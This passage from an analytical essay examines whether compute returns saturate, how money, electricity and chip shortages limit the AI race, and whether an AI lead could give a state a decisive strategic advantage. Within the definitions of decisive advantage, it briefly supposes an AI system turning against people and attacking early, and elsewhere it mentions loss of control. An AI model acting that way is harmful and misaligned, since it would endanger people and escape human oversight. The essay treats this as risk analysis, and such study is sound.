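Another reply, the simplest but the one with the least evidence, is that compute also determines how many copies of a model a developer can run. Loss measures only the quality of one model. With twice as many chips, a company can run twice as many copies. If there is equally useful work for all of them, its output doubles, even if the model itself has stopped improving.

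IAPS suggests that people may be able to turn compute directly into many kinds of cognitive labour over the coming decade or decades, since companies are trying to build more capable and reliable AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. It notes that a leading Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years ago, after inflation. The price increase shows that buyers want more chips than they can get, but it doesn't show that the millionth copy of a model will be as useful as the first.

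The value of each additional unit of compute depends on the work it is used for. A thousand copies of an AI system can search a thousand programs for security flaws with little loss of efficiency, but if they all work on one design, they may mostly repeat one another. A company that sells the output of its copies also lowers the price as it sells more. A state that uses them to attack computer networks doesn't face falling prices, though it may run out of worthwhile targets. Fogelson and her co-authors ask what happens when one actor uses a growing budget to do more tasks rather than to think longer about each. They expect the answer to vary widely between fields and do not try to estimate it.

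### Doing more with the same compute

The convergence argument also depends on how fast everyone learns to use compute better (algorithmic efficiency). Researchers usually measure this by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and their estimates differ enormously.

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the estimate covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The cost of running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen at a similar rate, about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. IAPS gives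 the example of DeepSeek-V3, which in late 2024 matched the original GPT-4 of 2023 at about a tenth of the training cost. That is a fall of nearly fourfold a year, including some gain from better chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, a MIRI researcher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute to date. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold each year, and a weighted average that relies on the researcher's own judgement implies 60-fold. For the following year, the researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

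The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The threefold estimate covers pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text, while MIRI's includes later training and measures how fast developers can match a level others have already reached. Catching up can take much less compute than leading. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Data are also scarce because companies seldom publish their training compute, and a model trained to do well on tests can look more efficient than it is. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

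The rate of efficiency growth affects how soon a follower can match the leader's present level. Suppose a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's training compute and never gets any more. It would reach that level in two and a half years if efficiency triples every year, or in eight months if efficiency grows 60-fold every year.

Some improvements help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI reports that in experiments the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. If that extrapolation is even roughly right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas available to everyone actually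 depends on having more compute.

GPT-5, however, outperformed GPT-4.5 even though it probably used less training compute. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, score it at 2.65 on a scale that combines many tests, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Leading models typically improve by that much in about a year. GPT-5 got its score in a setting that lets it reason at length before answering, so run-time compute explains some of the gain, but better training data and methods probably explain more. Epoch AI also finds in a review that capabilities rose over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason.

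GPT-5 shows that a developer can gain a great deal without a larger training run. But a larger run with the same methods might have produced a still better model, so these gains are not evidence that OpenAI had enough compute.

### A steady rise

Individual tests are a poor guide to long-run progress because models soon score close to 100% on them. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, with a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. They predict a model's score on a test from the difference between the two, and the score should be 50% when they are equal. Their calculation uses neither dates nor compute, yet the capability of the leading models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year.

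Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months later, scored 167.

A score that rises in a straight line over time can still reflect diminishing returns to compute, because compute has grown exponentially. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer that starts with one unit of compute therefore has 5 after a year, 25 after two and 125 after three. The first 14 points took 4 additional units, the next 14 took 20, and the 14 after that took 100, so each additional unit yielded a fifth as much as it did a year earlier. These figures overstate compute's contribution, because better algorithms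 and data produced some of the points.

The apparent returns to compute also depend on how capability is measured, and neither index points nor task length is the right scale for every purpose. Ho and his co-authors found that their capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, and that a rise of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long. Returns diminish quickly in index points, but the same progress measured in hours of work per task has outpaced the fivefold growth in training compute, though again with help from better algorithms and data.

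### Capability and relative position

In a race, the value of an improvement also depends on what rivals have. Fogelson and her co-authors call a reward positional if it depends on rank, as when a government contract goes to the developer with the best model. The leading developer can keep winning such contracts even as its lead in capability shrinks towards zero.

A chess program running on a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so a person who only wants to beat human players has no use for more compute. A person who enters a program in a tournament against other programs still benefits from more, because the opponents keep improving.

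In the board-game studies, a player's strength rises as a power of its compute. If two players have compute C₁ and C₂, and the power is r, the first wins with probability

C₁^r / (C₁^r + C₂^r)

This is Tullock's contest formula with compute in place of spending, so only the ratio of the two players' compute matters. If r = 1 and the players are equal, 1% more compute raises a player's chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point, whether each has 10²⁰ FLOP or 10²⁶. The same 1% improves capability much less at the larger scale. It lowers a language model's loss by about 0.0013 at 10²⁰ FLOP but by only 0.00015 at 10²⁶, a drop of almost nine-tenths.

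Premise 1 can therefore hold despite the diminishing returns in the scaling laws, but only where rewards are positional, meaning that they depend on performance relative to competitors. Even then, adding 1% to a larger stock of compute costs more, so a competitor still stops buying chips when the extra chance of winning is worth less than their price. The formula also stops applying if both sides approach perfect play.

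Companies face both kinds of reward. A customer who wants invoices sorted needs an accurate, cheap model and gains little from a better one. A trading firm or a bidder for a large contract may need to beat its rivals. States face positional rewards more often, because a country's security depends on its strength relative to its adversaries. A defence ministry whose systems could stop every cyberattack known last year may still need better systems if its adversary has improved since.

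## What limits the supply of compute

Even if no competitor ever has enough compute, outside limits could still constrain the race. Building more compute requires money, electricity, and factories that can make processors and memory chips. By late 2026 all of these were under strain, though each shortage affected some competitors more than others.

### Money

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet spend the most on data centres. The *Financial Times* put their capital spending (buildings, chips and other equipment) at about $410 billion in 2025. After first-quarter earnings, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion in the third quarter and puts their latest plans for the year at $720–740 billion.

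The rise from $410 billion to $725 billion is 77%. The table shows spending if it kept growing at that rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates $1 trillion with about 3% of US output, and the table uses the same ratio.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of today's US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
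| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 12% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 21% |

All private investment in the United States, including houses and factories, comes to a little under a fifth of output. Four companies would be investing about as much as the whole private sector does now. This is not strictly impossible, because they can build and borrow abroad, but another year of 77% growth would bring the total to $12.6 trillion. That rate can hardly last beyond 2030 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

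Forecasts already imply that spending growth will slow. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 37%. At that growth rate, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2034 instead of 2030.

The companies can no longer pay for much more spending out of income. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Most of them can still borrow. But the rating agency Moody's counted about $770 billion of debt at the four companies and Oracle in mid-2026, plus $2.8 trillion of commitments mostly not included in that debt, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Moody's analysts warned that higher financing costs could eventually curb spending.

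Money limits states less than it limits private investors. The United States spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on its armed forces, and it devoted more than a third of its output to fighting the Second World War. A government that thought its survival depended on compute could pay for far more than investors would, but it would still have to wait for power and chips.

### Electricity

The largest AI data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Connecting it to the grid can take longer. Moody's reports that the wait is years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs.

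Developers of several American projects therefore plan to build their own power plants, but gas turbines are scarce too. The Week's *Data centers* also describes shortages of workers, slow permits and local opposition, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, an Oracle data centre, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself financially from delay or cancellation. According to a count cited by Ferguson, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025.

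These delays can reduce spending even when demand hasn't fallen. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. At the same time, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

### Processors and memory

According to IAPS, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. That is less than a tenth of what TSMC's four biggest indirect customers in the United States plan to spend. TSMC would be left with idle factories if demand collapsed, so it has reason to expand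 more cautiously than its customers would like.

AI processors also need fast memory beside them. To generate each token, a rack of chips has to read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it reads the parameters in about 0.9 milliseconds. One reading can serve hundreds of users at once, but the rack must also read a separate record of each user's earlier text. For a request of 8,000 tokens, this record is a little over a quarter of a gigabyte, and it grows as the text gets longer. An AI agent working through a large codebase therefore makes heavy use of memory, and processors can sit idle while they wait for data.

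Customers have already reserved almost all the AI memory that manufacturers expect to make in 2027 and 2028, according to Moody's. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta attributed an increase in its 2026 budget to higher component prices. Some of the growth in capital spending therefore buys no additional compute.

### How long training can outgrow supply

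Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Individual sites have also grown quickly. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit. The largest site in September 2024 had the capacity of 100,000, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. If that pace continued, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by then, so the record may start to grow more slowly unless someone else builds a bigger site.

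Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while because they still use only part of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. Epoch AI imagines two companies that start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

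Once companies have nearly all the available compute, their share can grow no further, and their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so for compute purchases to quadruple every year, spending would have to multiply by 2.7 every year. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not predict a sudden halt in progress, because even with flat spending companies would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

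### Why a shortage is not a saturation point

A supply limit slows competitors' purchases of compute, but they still want more, which they would not at a saturation point. Chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, after a year in which the world's stock of AI compute had tripled. If companies had enough compute, rents should have fallen as new data centres opened. More efficient software has not satisfied demand either. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, though Epoch AI considers that estimate highly uncertain.

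### How scarcity leads to denial

Each chip a developer buys leaves one fewer for its rival if supply is fixed, but not if factories can make more on request.

Suppose two developers have 40 units of compute each, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined total. If one developer buys an extra unit, its chance rises from 50% to 50.6%. If the rival would otherwise have bought that unit, the first developer's chance without it would be 49.4%, so the unit is worth 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.6. Half of that value comes from keeping the unit away from the rival, so a developer may want chips that it cannot use yet.

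Companies can secure their share of compute through long contracts. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald. Such contracts leave less for later competitors to buy. They do not prove an intention to block competitors, because a company that only feared a shortage would sign them too.

Companies also sell scarce compute to one another. In 2026, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. This suggests that xAI either doubted it could win the race or did not expect the winner to take everything.

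States have more power to refuse a sale, and refusing is easier when there are few suppliers. IAPS compares chips to oil, which the United States stopped selling to Japan in 1941, and says production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated. American export controls already exploit this concentration. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that governments should treat a decision to supply hundreds of thousands of advanced chips more like an agreement on military bases than ordinary export licensing. When Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more Nvidia chips a year, the discussions covered where the chips would be, who would operate them and what obligations would come with them.

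### Limits that fall unequally

A shortage that slows every competitor by the same proportion leaves their relative positions unchanged. The memory shortage comes closest to doing this, while other limits favour one side. Even so, companies that reserved memory supplies early will suffer less from the shortage.

Chips are the tighter limit for China. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, said in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Huawei's own target for its top chip in 2026 was only 600,000. Oracle alone delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors to customers in one recent quarter. Rostoum notes that Huawei's chips also still lag well behind Nvidia's for frontier training.

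Electricity limits the United States more than chips do. Rostoum warns that a country's advantage will erode, however many chips it has, if it cannot supply power to gigawatt-scale sites. Slow grid connections could therefore reduce the American lead in compute, but only if China obtains enough chips to use its own electricity.

Money is the limit that varies most between companies. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* finds that, of five large builders, only Microsoft covered its latest quarter's spending from operations. Construction delays also protect companies that have already built. Grace Peters (2026) points out in *Continued Pessimism About AI Stocks Is Unjustified* that existing data centres become more valuable when new ones are harder to build.

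### Whether investors will stop first

Investors may stop funding the growth in compute before physical shortages end it. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, expects the makers of AI models to become low-margin suppliers of a commodity. If he is right, profits will be smaller than investors assume.

Investors are already uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its third-quarter results, in their worst trading day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to increase capital spending.

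Customers were more confident, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies in the middle of 2026, and found that 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned to cut them. But cloud revenue may overstate demand from people who use AI, because AI developers are major cloud customers and pay partly with money from their investors. Free cash flow has also fallen much faster than new revenue could replace it. J.P. Morgan's private bank expects it to reach its lowest point in 2027 and turn positive in 2028, so the evidence does not yet show whether the spending will be profitable.

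If spending falls, the reason will matter. A company may stop building because another data centre would not earn back its cost, which is the kind of equilibrium that contest models predict. But if it stops because nobody will lend to it, it still wants more compute and will resume when credit returns. Governments may also step in with their own money if they believe a rival state is still building.

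## What would make an advantage decisive

A government that expected the leading state to eventually dominate all the others would have reason to keep building after investors had stopped. Under Premise 2, enough AI capability would give its owner that dominance. Whether this is plausible depends on what the leader would need to do to dominate the others, and on how a better model would let it do that.

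### Three definitions

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. A state that could dominate the world but chose not to would still have one. The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner might need to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

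*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a weaker standard, a major strategic advantage, defined as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe could mean ten million or more deaths. Sotala set this standard because an AI system that turned against people could do enormous harm without being able to take over. Such a system might attack early, despite a poor chance of success, if it expected another AI to act first. Several states can have a major advantage at once, as some nuclear powers do now.

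Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* redefines Bostrom's term. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to advance. This definition is looser than Bostrom's in one respect, because the leader does not yet have to rule anyone, though Pimpale expects that an actor who can freeze its rivals' technology will eventually dominate them. It is stricter in another, because a weapon that its owner would never use does not count, so the same weapon could be decisive for a dictatorship but not for a democracy.

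### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Experts and officials regularly compare this period to the possible arrival of superintelligence, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. In theory the advantage was overwhelming. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes serious discussion at the time of how to exploit it, including the option of building up the arsenal, making threats and attacking if those failed. Pimpale reports that senior officers were among those who advocated a preventive war, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Soviet spies passed American secrets to Moscow, and the monopoly ended after four years.

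The United States may never have met Bostrom's definition. According to declassified American figures, it had only 9 bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 at the end of 1948. The Soviet Union had lost much of its territory and army to Germany in 1941 and still won the war, and American planners feared that its troops could overrun much of Western Europe. A few dozen bombs might not have defeated it, let alone given the United States control of the world.

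Sotala's standard of ten million deaths is easier to apply. If each bomb had killed about 100,000 people, roughly the toll at Hiroshima, the United States would have needed 100 bombs to meet it. The American stock did not pass that number until 1949, though a war fought with fewer bombs could have killed as many people by other means. The power to kill on this scale would not have given the United States control over anyone.

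The monopoly was not decisive by Pimpale's test, because the United States lacked the will to stop the Soviet programme and perhaps also the ability. It still lacked the will in the 1950s, when it remained far ahead. President Eisenhower objected that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". However, a more ruthless government with the same bombs might have passed the test. To judge whether it is safe, a rival therefore has to guess what the leading country's next government would be willing to do.

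The American monopoly on atomic bombs is good evidence that a large lead does not automatically lead to dominance. 80,000 Hours estimates that it lasted about seven times as long as the current American lead in AI models. But the comparison has two weaknesses. AI may help to design better AI, while atomic bombs were no help in designing better bombs. And a state might be able to use AI to set back a rival's technology without killing millions of people, which would make it much easier to muster the political will.

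### Possible in theory, doubtful in practice

In a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. The theoretical thesis is that someone could develop an AI system that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The practical thesis is that the United States can do so in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. The case for racing needs both, and someone can accept the first but reject the second. The case must also account for China, which might respond by starting a similar project or trying to stop the American one.

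Mateusz doubts the practical thesis because large advantages have often failed to produce control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not get the political outcomes it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted contact, though Mateusz concedes that outsiders have little to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but they also show that success depends on the goal. American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks and then failed to build the Iraq they wanted. A leader that only had to stop a rival's AI programme, as in Pimpale's definition, would have an easier task than one that had to govern the rival's country.

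Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* by asking how large the gap would have to be. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, a state with a level 30 system might dominate rivals at level 15 but not at level 29. They find this at least as plausible as the view advocates of racing seem to hold, that a system at some level would dominate every weaker one, even those just one level below. If the advantage does depend on the size of the gap, being first is worth little unless the leader can also get far ahead.

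Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a decisive advantage would be hard to achieve. Developers meet diminishing returns at the frontier, while followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that saw itself losing might also turn to sabotage or force. Finally, a state has an advantage only if it still controls the AI. Very fast progress could widen the gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely. They consider none of these points conclusive, since AI could also help developers secure their systems.

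Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then apply these doubts to the incentive to race. In their first table, a state scores 4 if it races alone and 3 if nobody races, so racing is the better choice even if the rival holds back. Because a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates assume, they lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. In the same table, a state whose rival races scores 1 if it races too and 0 if it does not, so racing never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better. A state has a reason to hold back only if doing so makes the rival less likely to race, and they argue separately that it would.

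### From better models to better weapons

A better model gives a state no military power until it leads to better weapons, or to an economy that can pay for more of them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI and based partly on interviews with senior security experts, makes the boldest case that this would happen quickly. In its scenario, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so the technology would advance by a century in the following ten years. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and deter an attack only as long as they are hard to find. Before the last of them was deployed, sensors would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of its service life. Military planners have no experience of "a century of military science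 occurring every decade".

The tenfold figure is an assumption meant to show what would be at stake, and Pruet and colleagues say that nobody can soundly project how much AI will speed up science. Expert opinion varies widely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would prolong the use of those theories. Researchers already use AI to search for superconductors, which could make submarine detectors more sensitive, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Even a successful design would need prototypes and sea trials, which take time no matter how quickly AI produces the design.

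If AI did speed up military science tenfold, short leads would matter more. A lead of six and a half months would be worth almost five and a half years of ordinary progress, which is more than the four years of the nuclear monopoly. But the leader would still have only six and a half calendar months to build something and decide to use it. Whether that is enough depends mostly on factories and armed forces.

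### From weapons to armed forces

Amodei thinks that if China led in AI, projects linked to the Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", and he gives AI-driven drones as an example. Drones are a sensible example because they are cheap and numerous, and a software update could improve a whole fleet at once. Pruet and colleagues cite the war in Ukraine as evidence that unmanned systems can already threaten large and expensive weapons.

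Bauschard replies that a higher benchmark score does not give a country more drones, and that the country with the best model may not have the most factories. For instance, the United States could lead in mathematics and military software while China led in robotics. Bauschard would therefore ignore general rankings and look for a specific gap, such as one side having software that can attack the other's weapons and that the other side cannot detect or counter.

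Armed forces also have to learn to use the AI they are given. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on this assimilation, and compared an unprepared force to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Some historical evidence supports his view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly.

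None of these delays cancels a lead automatically. If both sides need three years to turn a model into a fielded weapon, the side that started six months earlier still finishes six months earlier. The lead disappears only if the follower builds or adapts faster, as it might with more factories or a less rigid military.

### How rivals adapt to a superior weapon

Even a superior weapon in large numbers may bring less than its owner expects, because opponents adapt. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026) studies this using the children's game. In the ordinary version, each player uses each move a third of the time, and neither has an advantage. Lohn gives one player a new move, Dynamite, which beats Rock and Paper and loses only to Scissors. That player no longer needs Paper, because Dynamite does at least as well against every move.

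If the player always chose Dynamite, the opponent would always answer with Scissors. In equilibrium, the opponent raises its use of Scissors from three games in nine to four, and the Dynamite player responds by playing Rock in four games out of nine, Dynamite in three and Scissors in two. Against Scissors, now the opponent's most common move, the Dynamite player wins four games with Rock and loses three with Dynamite. Against Rock, it wins three and loses two, and against Paper it wins five and loses four. Whatever the opponent does, the Dynamite player comes out one win ahead in nine games on average. With draws counted as half, its chance of winning rises from 50% to only 55.6%.

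Lohn also solves larger games in which each ordinary move beats one other move and loses to one. By his formula, a Dynamite with a single weakness never gives its owner more than about a 56% chance of winning these games. Removing a weakness helps more than beating additional moves, and the benefit of beating more moves eventually levels off. Only a Dynamite that beats everything wins every round, and if both players have it, every round is a draw. Premise 2 requires that AI be close to this perfect version and that the rival not have it.

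Rivals will usually have some AI of their own, so Lohn also gives the opponent a weaker Dynamite. In a game with seven moves, the stronger Dynamite beats three of them and is worth one extra win in 35 games when the opponent has no Dynamite. If the opponent has one that beats only two moves, the stronger player's edge can fall to one extra win in 45 games. With a different choice of two moves, the opponent gains the edge, with one extra win in 56 games. In that version, the weaker Dynamite beats a move that would otherwise have helped expose its weakness.

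The model explains well why greater capability does not always bring greater advantage, but it is a poor guide to how large a military advantage would be. A player who loses a round can play again, whereas a state might not survive losing a war. The player's opponent also knows exactly what Dynamite does and already has Scissors. A state facing an unfamiliar weapon would have to discover its weakness and might have to develop a countermeasure.

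Such a surprise seems most likely in cyber operations, because software needs no factory and can spread in seconds. A state whose AI found weaknesses much faster than its rival could repair them might disrupt weapons, communications and the rival's own AI programme. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even wars involving leading cyber powers have seen few attacks with a very large impact. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, took years to prepare. Mateusz argues that the hardest part of such an operation is gathering intelligence and arranging access, and that AI has less training data for these tasks than for writing code. Defenders will use AI too, so the outcome depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, which nobody knows.

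### Defeating nuclear retaliation

A state with far better conventional forces and cyber weapons would still face rivals that could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani regard this threat of retaliation as the most important limit on what AI can do for a state. As long as rivals keep a secure second strike, they argue, AI will not give anyone total dominance. But if AI did undermine deterrence, they agree it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate" (Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*).

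*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough AI lead could end the protection that mutual deterrence has given since the late 1950s. The paper breaks deterrence down into conditions that must all hold. A country's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of its weapons must survive an attack, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about. An attacker with such a lead would need to defeat only one of these conditions. It might learn to locate hidden weapons, interfere with the chain of command, or build defences that stop most of the missiles.

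But the attack would have to be nearly perfect. If it disabled 99% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, about the size of China's, six would remain. The attacker would also have to be confident of success without ever having tried such a strike, against an opponent working to prevent it. World domination would require disarming more than one rival. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts such a strike as decisive only if it disables all other states' arsenals at the same time and spares the attacker unacceptable damage.

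Rivals could also respond before they became vulnerable, by hiding their weapons better or building more of them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that nuclear arsenals give rivals time to do this, but argues that a state without a comparable AI base would not adapt fast enough and would eventually lose its power. This is the best reply to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, but it holds only if one state stays far ahead in AI for years. A rival a few months behind would be using nearly the same AI to protect its own weapons.

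To achieve dominance, the leader must turn AI models into weapons, turn those weapons into fielded forces, defeat rivals' countermeasures, and then defeat their retaliation. If each of these four steps had an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all four would succeed would be 24%. The steps are probably not independent, because an AI system good enough to transform weapons research might also be good at running factories, planning operations and finding submarines. The chance of overall success could therefore be well above 24%, but it would fall if the leader had to finish every step before rivals caught up.

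An advantage that isn't decisive can still be valuable. Mateusz considers a United States that would win a war with heavy losses, or could bargain from a much stronger position, but could not dictate terms. Other states would have good reason to fear that outcome. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losers that stayed independent could still catch up. This weaker advantage is therefore more a reason to keep competing than to sprint desperately.

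Premise 2 is less plausible for companies than for states. A company has no army or nuclear deterrent, and the government of the country where it operates can seize its data centres. Pimpale observes that a non-state actor would usually have to keep a decisive capability secret, because the state would neutralise the capability if it found out. For most companies, a decisive advantage would mean control of a market.

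### Thresholds and degrees

Premise 2 is most alarming if advantage arrives suddenly. A threshold capability is one that abruptly changes the contest when someone first acquires it. Sotala suggests that a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, could make a system dangerous even if it were mediocre in other fields. He adds that how capable a system must be to pose a danger depends on the defences it faces. A cyber capability that crosses the threshold against one country's networks may fall short against better protected ones, or against the same networks a year later.

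Pruet and colleagues distinguish two extremes. AI might improve gradually as developers add resources, so that a small lead brings a small advantage, or it might improve in jumps, so that a small lead at the right moment brings a decisive advantage. They place "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in narrow areas, between these extremes, and cite recent progress in cybersecurity. They note that capabilities such as mathematics, coding and writing have so far tended to improve together. If that continues, the first developer to cross one threshold will probably be the first to cross many.

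A small improvement in an AI system can produce a large jump in advantage. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning. Suppose a tempting military move leads to disaster eight decisions later. A system that can look only seven decisions ahead will fall into the trap, while one that can look eight ahead will avoid it. The second system is only slightly better, but its owner can now set such traps for an opponent that cannot see them. But a war contains many traps of different depths. If some need six decisions of foresight, some eight and some twelve, each improvement helps with a few more, and the overall advantage grows gradually.

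The speed of progress also affects whether a threshold is decisive. Pimpale expects AI built like today's language models to take months or years, rather than hours or weeks, to go from human level to far beyond it. Several projects could then be advancing quickly at the same time, and the others could cross the threshold before the leader had made much use of it.

The atomic bomb was one of the clearest thresholds in military technology, since a country either had one or did not. Yet the United States crossed it in 1945 with almost no bombs and needed years to build an arsenal that could threaten the whole of the Soviet Union. Its strategic advantage grew slowly enough for a rival to build its own bomb. Automating AI research could be different if it sped up later advances, so that the leader pulled further ahead while its rivals were still trying to catch up.

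## AI that speeds up AI research

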